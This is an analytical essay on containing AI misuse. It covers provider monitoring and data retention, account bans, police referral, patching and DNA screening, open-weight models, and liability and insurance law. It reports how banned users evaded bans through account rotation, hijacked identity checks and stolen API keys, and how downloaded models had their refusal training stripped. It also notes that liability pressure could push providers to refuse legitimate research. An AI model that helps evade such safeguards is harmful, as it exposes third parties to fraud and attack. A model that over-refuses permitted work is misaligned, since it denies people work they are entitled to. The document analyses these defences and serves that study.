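In August 2026, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

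Anthropic changed its approach in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which businesses can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the flags. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period in November.

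Sending the flags to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose access key is being used by a thief. But if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, they will receive the warning. OpenAI can still act on a warning itself, but its staff have to decide without seeing the conversation unless the customer shares it.

### Suspensions, bans and identity checks

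A provider can respond to suspicious activity in stages. In the Clymer safety case, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

Suspensions matter most when human review is slow, because they stop the user from collecting more answers in the meantime. But they also lock out honest users until somebody reads their conversations.

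Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 percent of the number of appeals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

Banned users can also come back. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location because Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran.

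Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but criminals can get around them too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who lured people to a copy of another company's verification page. The victims completed a real identity check, and the criminal then took over the verified session.

Other attackers steal the access keys of paying customers, so they do not need their own accounts. Their requests mix with the customer's ordinary traffic, and the customer pays the bill. Blocking the key stops the thief but also interrupts the customer's service until they install a new key.

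### Referral to the police

The police can sometimes stop a person who already has all the answers he needs, which an account ban cannot do. Greenblatt proposes that providers report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI, and the passport check would show investigators whom to look for.

According to de Mello Barreto, US law allows such reports in some circumstances but does not clearly require them. A provider can disclose conversations in response to a proper legal demand, or in an emergency if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A user who is still months away from a working weapon may not fit the emergency exception.

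The law is stricter about sexual images of children, and providers must report any they find. Anthropic submitted 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched an upload to a known image. A provider cannot recognise a new weapons project by matching it to a known file, so somebody has to judge what the user intends before calling the police.

### What users had done before the ban

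Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report does not give the exact time from first misuse to ban for the cases below, so the table shows the period of activity that can be established.

| Operation | Known period of misuse | What had happened before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen key | They had broken into a French retail chain and attacked other organisations |
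| French-speaking political hacker | One month on stolen keys | The hacker had got into at least 14 organisations, copied 12 to 26 gigabytes of data and published a tool for looking up a movement's supporters by name |
| Fake news network run by a French advertising agency | At least 11 weeks | It had published 8,913 articles on about 70 websites, with few real readers |
| Fake news producer in Bangladesh | Not stated | The producer had generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
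| Consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Not stated | The consultant had built a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards |
| Surveillance company profiling people in Iran and the Gulf | Not stated | The project was still a pilot, with no sign that the later stages had reached real targets |

The 11 weeks start on September 11, 2025, when the network's websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. They end at the beginning of December, the earliest the ban could have come within the period the report covers.

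A ban after three weeks may protect later victims, but by then the attackers already have the earlier victims' data. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in 34 hours.

These cases weaken Greenblatt's apparent assumption that a provider would have plenty of time to ban an attacker. He suggested that a provider might keep cybercrime damage below $100 million by preventing more than 100,000 malicious queries. But teams of AI agents can send requests in parallel, day and night, so even a very long series may not take many days.

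Late detection worked better against fake news, because fake news does little harm until people read it. Anthropic often sees fake news operations while their creators are still planning campaigns and writing material. Most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine attention, so even a network that had run for 11 weeks had done limited damage.

The ban had little effect in Mali because the surveillance system runs on the user's own computers, using AI models installed there. Closing the Claude account stopped further design work but left the finished system running.

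Anthropic found these cases and chose to publish them, and it describes them as unusually notable. It separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but only included accounts with enough detail to study. Users it never caught may have been active for much longer. All the operations in the table used models less capable than Fable and Mythos, so they are not a test of the 30-day rule.

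### Privacy

A provider has to let strangers read many innocent people's conversations to catch a few malicious users. Suppose a biology service receives a million queries a day, of which 10 are malicious. If experts read the most suspicious 0.1 percent (1,000 queries a day) and catch 5 percent of the malicious ones, they find one malicious query every two days, or one for every 2,000 they read.

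Greenblatt thinks providers should set the expectation that queries to powerful models are not private, much like emails to a contractor. That comparison may suit a company's software project, but many people also tell chatbots about their health, fears and relationships. Lawyers and drug companies often face rules about who may see their files. Letting a customer's own staff review flagged queries helps such firms, but it gives employees no privacy from their employer.

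Forrester also worried that safety monitoring could let the government see customers' data, and noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order. That order concerns government access to new models before release, not access to users' conversations, so the connection is weak. The more direct risk is that investigators will demand any records that exist.

A legal duty to monitor would raise constitutional questions in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that requires banks to keep records of customers' transactions and report some of them. But the Court has since given stronger protection to some digital records, such as mobile phone location history, and conversations with an AI model can reveal even more. De Mello Barreto concludes that a duty to monitor everything might be unconstitutional. He suggests limiting automated monitoring to specific signs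 of catastrophic misuse, setting deadlines for deleting the data, and banning its use in investigations of other crimes.

Requiring companies to report only what they find would intrude less, but it could discourage them from looking. Companies could also run models on users' own devices or develop ways to process encrypted requests without reading them. Either would protect privacy, but companies could no longer see the series of requests that makes late detection possible.

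The loss of privacy from storing conversations is easiest to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic and the user needs many answers to cause it, because a reviewer who finds one suspicious query can still stop the rest. Anthropic limits retention to its most capable models, which follows this reasoning only in part, because the policy also covers conversations on subjects where no series of answers could lead to a catastrophe. Storing only conversations about biology and hacking would protect more people's privacy, but an attacker could then avoid scrutiny by disguising a request as one about another subject.

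## Limiting the damage once information has spread

Closing an account does not take back the answers a user already has. Other people can still contain the harm, as a bank does when it freezes stolen funds. The four measures in the table make the information less useful or keep it from reaching more people, though they do not recall it.

| Measure | What must happen before the harm | How fast it works | What remains |
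|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | The maker writes a fix and each operator installs it | Hours for some operators, never for others | Unpatched machines; break-ins that have already happened |
| Replacing stolen credentials | The owner notices the theft and cancels them | Minutes, once someone notices | Data the thief has copied; other ways in that he has set up |
| Screening DNA orders | The supplier recognises a dangerous order and refuses it | Before the order ships | Suppliers that do not screen; the knowledge itself |
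| Removing intimate images | Someone finds each copy and the platform deletes it | Up to 48 hours after a request under US law | Private copies; the people who have already looked |

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Information can lose its value to attackers even while it stays public. Anthropic relies on this in a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could discover it. If the jailbreak scores zero for taking attackers beyond their existing tools, its overall rating is also zero. The rating can go up if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix.

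One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would be severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

A zero means that the model adds nothing to what attackers already have, but the flaw can still be dangerous. A server that still runs the 2021 software is as easy to break into as it was then. When someone publishes working attack code, the rating for a jailbreak that produces the same code drops to nearly zero, while the danger to unpatched servers increases. Publicity made Log4Shell less dangerous only because it led people to install the fix. If someone published a complete method for making a pathogen, a similar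 scale for biology would give a model's copy of it a zero, even though publication had made nobody safer.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Information can also become more dangerous over time. PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working attacks with help from AI. The two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without a password.

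The researchers reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the largest web hosts received fixes privately before the public release on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the release, and reports mass activity soon after it. Many operators were not ready to act that quickly and spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

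Once a software fix is published, users need to install it quickly, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In July 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the website software, about 90 minutes after its makers released the patch (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026), so an administrator who was asleep that night could not have installed it first.

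The PHP attackers were slower. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses by October 26. The confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. News of real victims came two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream had found 25 compromised servers, three of them in a US government-affiliated network.

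Those servers were firewalls running PHP 8.0. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and earlier get no official fix, so the owners had to rely on the firewall's manufacturer. Old software inside other products is a common reason patching leaves so many machines exposed.

Whittaker thinks the private head start for large hosts probably prevented many break-ins. He also says the flaws were hard to exploit, which would have limited break-ins anyway, so the outcome is weak evidence for either explanation. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. At the end of October, millions of sites and servers were still unpatched. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related flaw reopened the same route of attack in November.

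### More flaws than fixes

AI is also finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos models (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

The best public record of what happens next comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source programs. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

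Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes, saying that maintainers, the people who look after each program, have fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this counts every flaw with a released fix, whether or not the maintainers answered Anthropic's report.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison, but the backlog is real. Anthropic's broader count looks somewhat better. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent. By November the share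 was 12 percent.

Human labor limits how quickly software flaws can be fixed. Experts have to check that each finding is real, and Anthropic has sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that check, leaving them to do it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Once a fix is ready, it protects only the systems whose operators install it.

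While a reported flaw waits to be fixed, someone else may find it. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Researchers usually give maintainers a period of secrecy before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies from 2027 and was made because AI makes rediscovery more likely, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. If criminals will soon find a flaw anyway, secrecy protects users for less time. But if a maintainer cannot finish the fix in 30 days, publication could give attackers the details before the fix is ready.

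So far attackers have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Maintainers may have fixed the others in time, or those flaws may never have been very useful to attackers.

### Replacing stolen credentials

A stolen password is easier to deal with than a software flaw because its owner can change it without waiting for anyone else to write a fix. But noticing the theft in time is difficult. A daily log review would have been too late to stop the three-hour ShinyHunters intrusion.

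Companies can avoid depending on detection by issuing credentials that expire. If a login token lasts an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, even if nobody learns of the theft. But he may use that hour to create an account of his own, which would still work after the token expires.

Attackers who break in through a software flaw can also steal login credentials. In the PHP attack on the firewalls, the intruders extracted credentials from the network behind them. Installing the patch afterwards would close that entry point but leave the stolen credentials working. The victims also had to replace those credentials and look for anything the attackers had left behind.

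Replacing a leaked password works because any other password would do as well. A fingerprint or a recording of someone's voice can also serve as a credential, but the person cannot get a new fingerprint or voice.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Once a method for making a pathogen has been published, nobody can quickly make people immune to that pathogen. But a person who has the method still needs materials, some of which come from companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Refusing an order can stop the project even if no AI provider noticed the conversation that led to it.

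Not all suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that has agreed to screen, estimate that they hold about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen can buy from them, so partial coverage protects less here than it does in software, where a patched server is safe even if others remain unpatched. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site.

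Suppliers that screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Because the testers were experts, the result is better evidence about skilled attackers than about amateurs following a chatbot's advice.

AI also makes screening harder, because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles the entry in the database. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on several screening programs in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The programs missed many of the redesigned sequences. After developers updated them, the programs caught on average 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Screening software therefore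 needs patches too, and suppliers have to install them before a dangerous order arrives.

Governments have mostly relied on suppliers to screen voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, but private buyers could use suppliers that didn't. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

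### Removing intimate images

With an intimate image, containment starts after the harm has begun. Each deletion limits how many more people will see the image.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Classmates can spread an image around a school in less time than that.

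Victims can also act before an image appears. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, uses the victim's device to compute a digital fingerprint of the image and shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms, which can then block matching uploads. This works well for a real photograph, since there may be only one, but someone with an image generator can make a new fake in a minute, and the old fingerprint will not match it.

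How well removal works depends a great deal on how the victim asks. The charity's helpline says it gets more than 90 percent of the images it reports taken down. But in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted on X 50 AI-made nude images of people who do not exist, then reported half as copyright violations and half as intimate images posted without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. At the time, US copyright law gave platforms a strong reason to remove material promptly, and no comparable federal law covered intimate images. The Take It Down Act is meant to close that gap, but the test predates the Act and cannot show whether it has.

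Neither approach reaches copies on people's phones or in private chats. A site that ignores the law may also keep the image up indefinitely.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is the hardest thing to contain because it can keep producing new dangerous answers. Its maker cannot recall or repair the copies, or see how people use them. The maker can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

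Users can also remove a model's safeguards after its release. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, explains that users can often disable filters on a downloaded model by changing a few lines of code. It cites a study in which researchers undid the refusal training of several Llama models for under $200. Models have changed since then, but anyone with the weights can still retrain them.

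Open-weight models limit how long a provider can keep an ability out of circulation by blocking it. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight models trailed the best public closed models by about three months in early December. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If a closed model gained a dangerous hacking ability in January, a downloadable model might offer the same ability by August, even if the closed model's provider blocked it perfectly.

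These estimates are only a rough guide to misuse, since a model that scores well on benchmarks may still fail at an attacker's task. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware and some skill, so blocking may delay an amateur for longer than the gap suggests. Sophisticated attackers already mix their tools. The computers behind the PHP attack on the firewalls had Anthropic's Claude Code installed, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, from two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. A ban by Anthropic would have cut off only their access to Claude Code.

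A six-month delay is useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. That is plenty for a single well-run program, since Anthropic expects maintainers to fix a serious flaw in 30 days, but it looks short across all software. In the first seven months of Glasswing, about as long as Epoch AI's gap, maintainers released fixes for 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of those reports were only weeks old, so the figure understates how fast maintainers work, but few maintainers are likely to clear the backlog before downloadable models can find the same flaws.

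### Harms with a good defence and harms without one

When blocking can only delay the spread of an ability, people have to prepare for others to have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) calls this adaptation, which includes measures to prevent harmful use, protect people when it happens, and help them recover.

Adaptation works best when the defender can change the target and one repair protects many people. Software often meets both conditions, since a maintainer can fix a flaw once and protect every operator who installs the fix from attacks that use it. Maintainers can find flaws with the same AI models that criminals use, and they are allowed to change the code. Defenders may therefore gain more than attackers from a widely available model, if they can keep up with the repairs.

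Vaccines can protect millions of people from a biological attack, but they take a long time to develop. In 2020, regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested coronavirus vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international group that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even then, a contagious virus would have more than three months to spread, and manufacturing and distributing the doses would take longer. Better screening of DNA orders could prevent some attacks, but nearly every supplier would need to have it in place beforehand.

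The victim of a fake intimate image cannot change her face, and deleting one copy does not prevent the next fake. Downloadable image generators have been available since 2022, so one provider's filter cannot stop people from making these images with other tools. The filter still reduces the number of victims by stopping people who would not bother to install a generator themselves.

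## Liability for harm that money cannot repair

When the controls fail and containment comes too late, victims may sue the company whose service the offender used. Damages cannot restore a life or a person's privacy, but a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the harm.

### Paying victims and encouraging care

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that compensation alone cannot justify lawsuits. By the estimates he cites, legal fees and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance and some public schemes would pay victims more cheaply. The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, for example, delivers 85 percent of damages to victims, according to an estimate cited by Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If lawsuits are worth their cost, it must be largely because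 they make companies more careful.

Shavell shows how this works with a simple model. A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the smallest total cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its total cost of precautions and damages then equals society's, so the precautions that minimize the company's cost are also best for society. Suppose a provider can spend $2 million on a classifier that cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The classifier would save $5 million in expected damages, so the provider buys it. It would do so whether the loss was stolen money or lives, as long as a court would award $1 billion.

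The more common rule is negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. The provider would still buy the classifier if a court would fault it for not having one. But it would owe nothing for misuse that got past a reasonable classifier, so it would have no financial reason to serve fewer risky users or to fund research into safeguards that no court yet expects.

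### Liability or safety regulation?

The state can instead prescribe precautions in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four factors. The table applies these factors to card fraud and catastrophic AI misuse. For card fraud, the liable party is the bank or merchant that the card network's rules hold responsible, since thieves rarely pay.

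| Factor | Card fraud | Catastrophic AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Banks and merchants, from their own payments | Providers know their models and users; governments may know more about weapons programmes |
| Ability to pay | Usually good, because single losses are small | Poor, because the harm can exceed the company's value |
| Chance of escaping payment | Low once the cardholder complains, because the records identify the bank and the merchant | High, because nobody may connect the attack with a model |
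| Administrative cost | Low, because contracts settle who pays | High for each lawsuit, but lawsuits would be rare; regulators have to test models all the time |

All four factors favour liability for card fraud. For catastrophic AI misuse, two of them clearly favour regulation, because a company has too little to fear from a lawsuit if it cannot pay for the harm or expects nobody to trace the harm to it.

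The main argument for liability is that the provider knows more than the regulator. A regulator that had required Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have locked in a design that cost nearly 30 times as much to run as the version that replaced it. Liability would have left the choice of design to Anthropic. Liability also costs less to administer when accidents are rare, though the savings matter little compared with the harm a catastrophe would cause.

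Shavell concludes that the state should directly constrain activities with serious risks to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set the right standard and companies may escape lawsuits or lack the money to pay damages. For AI, that would mean requiring minimum safeguards by law and using liability to give companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger the regulator has missed.

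### Forbidding a harm or pricing it

The law can forbid people to cause a harm, or let them cause it and pay. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the classic account of this choice. Under a property rule, a person who wants something must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, a person may take or destroy it if they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even if both sides agree.

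Road accidents come under a liability rule because drivers cannot negotiate beforehand with every pedestrian they might hit. AI providers likewise cannot ask permission from everyone a user might harm, so the practical choice is between banning an activity and charging for the harm it causes.

Calabresi and Melamed give two reasons for a ban that bear on AI misuse. The first is that the harm may be so large that nobody would pay the full price, so calculating it is wasted effort. Their example is a sale of land to a polluter that would hurt a great many neighbours. Help with a pathogen is a similar case. The second is that there may be no acceptable, objective way to put a figure on the harm, which is true of a fake intimate image. Pricing suits more ordinary failures, such as a coding error that costs a customer $10,000.

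Courts can forbid an act in advance by issuing an injunction. They generally grant one only if the harm would be irreparable, meaning that damages paid afterwards would not be an adequate remedy. Disclosing a secret is a standard example, because no later order can make people forget it.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is an extreme example of this reasoning. A federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. He accepted that a mistaken ban would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but thought that mistakenly allowing publication might help bring about a nuclear war. The injunction against the magazine could not stop a newspaper that had similar information from printing it, and the government dropped the case after the newspaper did so, six months after the ban.

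An injunction also requires somebody to learn of the disclosure in advance and go to court. That is possible when a company announces that it will publish a model's weights, but not when a model gives one answer among millions, seconds after the user asks. Authorities that want to forbid dangerous answers have to act on the whole model, as the US government did when its order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

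### When the company cannot pay

A company has less incentive to prevent harm when it could not pay for all the damage. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that would remove the risk is worth buying from society's point of view, but the company can expect to save money by going without it.

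The company also gains nothing by making a catastrophe smaller unless the damage falls below $100 billion. If better containment reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion, the company would still be bankrupt. Weil's essay in *Noema*, *Your AI Breaks It?*, makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people. Once compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, the company has no financial reason to care about further harm.

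The chance of escaping a lawsuit reduces the incentive further. If victims could trace the attack to the company only one time in five, its expected liability would fall to $20 million. Shavell's usual remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of being held liable, which here means multiplying them by five. Increasing the damages does not help when the original amount already exceeds everything the company owns.

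Economists call companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little sign of this problem at the major AI developers. He worries more about the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that is expensive for one company but also benefits its rivals. The largest developers are worth far more than the company in the example, so he may be right about losses of a few billion dollars. But at $10 million per life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

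A tax could avoid the limit by charging for the risk before any accident. The company in the example could pay $1 billion for the expected harm, though it could never pay $1 trillion for the actual harm. But the government would have to know that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 percent, and even providers cannot reliably estimate the chance of such rare events.

### A chip-card rule for AI

Legislators could try to copy the chip-card rule by making providers pay for damage done with their models unless they had adopted a specified safeguard, such as a classifier that checks each answer together with the question. Whether this would work depends on who can prevent the harm, whether anyone can trace it to a model, and whether anyone can verify the safeguard.

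The provider is often best placed to prevent an attack that requires many dangerous answers, since nobody else may have seen a warning sign. A recipient's mail filter, however, might stop the harm from a phishing email more cheaply than the provider could. Trout sees growing agreement among scholars, with many caveats, that developers can generally reduce losses at lower cost than users or the businesses that deploy the models.

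Harm involving a model is much harder to trace than a card payment, which leaves a record identifying the merchant and the issuer. An attacker may use several models, as the people behind the PHP attack on the firewalls apparently did, and add what he learned from textbooks. If three models were equally likely to have supplied the decisive answer, and the court required proof that a particular provider was more likely than not the cause, none of the three providers would be liable. The court could instead make each pay a third of the damages, but it would first need to know which models the attacker had used.

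Much of that evidence would be in the providers' logs. Anthropic normally deletes its logs after 30 days, and a biological attack might come a year after the attacker's first question to the model. A liability rule could encourage providers to keep fewer logs. To prevent this, the rule would have to presume that a provider without logs was responsible, which would penalise providers for protecting their users' privacy.

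Whether a shop's terminal reads chips is easy to check, but how well a classifier works is harder to check. One provider's classifier may stop 95 percent of dangerous requests while another's stops half. If the rule required only a classifier, providers could comply by using the cheapest one. A regulator could set a minimum score on a secret set of test requests, but the provider would need a new test whenever it changed the model or a new jailbreak appeared.

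Clear standards have an advantage over lawsuits alone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes and that the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage companies from useful activities. They argue that when innovation benefits society more than the innovator, it may be worthwhile to assess companies in advance and set safety standards. A provider that could rely on such a standard might be more willing to answer a vaccine researcher.

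If a shop and a bank have both adopted chip cards, the bank normally pays for counterfeit fraud. But under a similar rule, an AI provider that had adopted the required safeguard would owe nothing, and the victims would bear the loss unless the law also created a fund for them. Even between banks and merchants, the US chip-card rule at first did more to change who paid for fraud than to reduce it.

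A liability shift would fit some smaller harms better. When a thief uses a customer's stolen access key, the customer and the provider already have a contract, and the bill shows how much the thief spent. The provider could pay the bill if it had not offered keys that expire quickly, and the customer could pay if it had declined to use them. This rule would not help anyone whose data the thief used the model to steal.

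### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in current US law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award more than the victim's loss (punitive damages) only in limited circumstances.

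Weil would close the first gap by applying strict liability to the development of frontier AI. US law already does this for blasting with dynamite and other uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when people are careful. For the second gap, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for and that is related to a catastrophic risk. For example, a user might try to poison thousands of people with a model's help but poison only three.

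In the earlier example, the company's expected liability was $900 million below the expected harm. If the company also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss over the same period, punitive damages of $9 billion for the near miss would make up the difference, since 10 percent of $9 billion is $900 million. The company could pay the $9 billion and would have a reason to reduce the risk beforehand.

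The method works only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of one is 1 percent, the damages have to be $90 billion, nearly the company's whole value. Below 0.9 percent, the required damages are more than the company can pay. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. He also concedes that it cannot address the pressure one company's advances put on its rivals to hurry.

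Courts would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If expert estimates ran from 0.01 to 1 percent instead of agreeing on 0.1 percent, the award for the same near miss could range from $900 million to $90 billion. An unpredictable penalty of that size might drive a careful company out of the market. The award would also face a constitutional obstacle, because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss. If the three poisoning victims received $10 million between them, a $9 billion award would be 900 times their loss.

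Companies might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A provider could block amateurs' questions about crude poisons but neglect the pathogens that only a few skilled users could make. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes giving the most weight to how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic one, so that companies gain most from measures that reduce both. That seems right in principle, but courts would also have to estimate how close the link is.

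Liability also covers only the harm caused by a provider's answers, not the harm caused by its refusals. If a provider refuses to help a researcher and a vaccine arrives a month late as a result, nobody has a realistic claim against the provider for the deaths caused by the delay. Very large damages for misuse could therefore lead a provider to refuse more requests than it should.

Other scholars give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil, who replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), thinks liability deals directly with the core policy problem. Ball finds it reasonably well suited to many ordinary harms but weakest as a way of governing frontier AI development. Shavell's factors favor the critics for attacks that come without warning, and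 Weil where smaller incidents are frequent and victims can trace them to a model.

### Insurance

Weil's framework, as presented in a talk at Harvard College (2026), also requires developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. Insurance increases the money available to victims, but it may make the developer less careful because the insurer pays for the harm. Shavell explains that this problem disappears if the insurer can observe the company's precautions. The insurer then sets the premium equal to the expected harm, so the company can lower its premium by lowering the risk.

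Insurers can inspect a company's controls, charge more if they are poor, or refuse to cover the company. Trout studies when these efforts outweigh the tendency of insured companies to take less care. He finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because the market does little to discipline the company for them. Customers leave a provider whose model gives them bad code, but they may not notice that it also helps bioterrorists.

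Ordinary insurance policies would not cover such a catastrophe. Trout, who works at a company that insures AI, is almost certain that they exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each incident. For example, a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim pays at most that amount for a data breach, even if the breach leads to 50 lawsuits.

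Smaller losses were mostly insured when Trout wrote in December 2025, often because older policies did not mention AI. Courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to write explicit exclusions. More insurers were adding them as losses from AI grew, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was introducing exclusions for generative AI.

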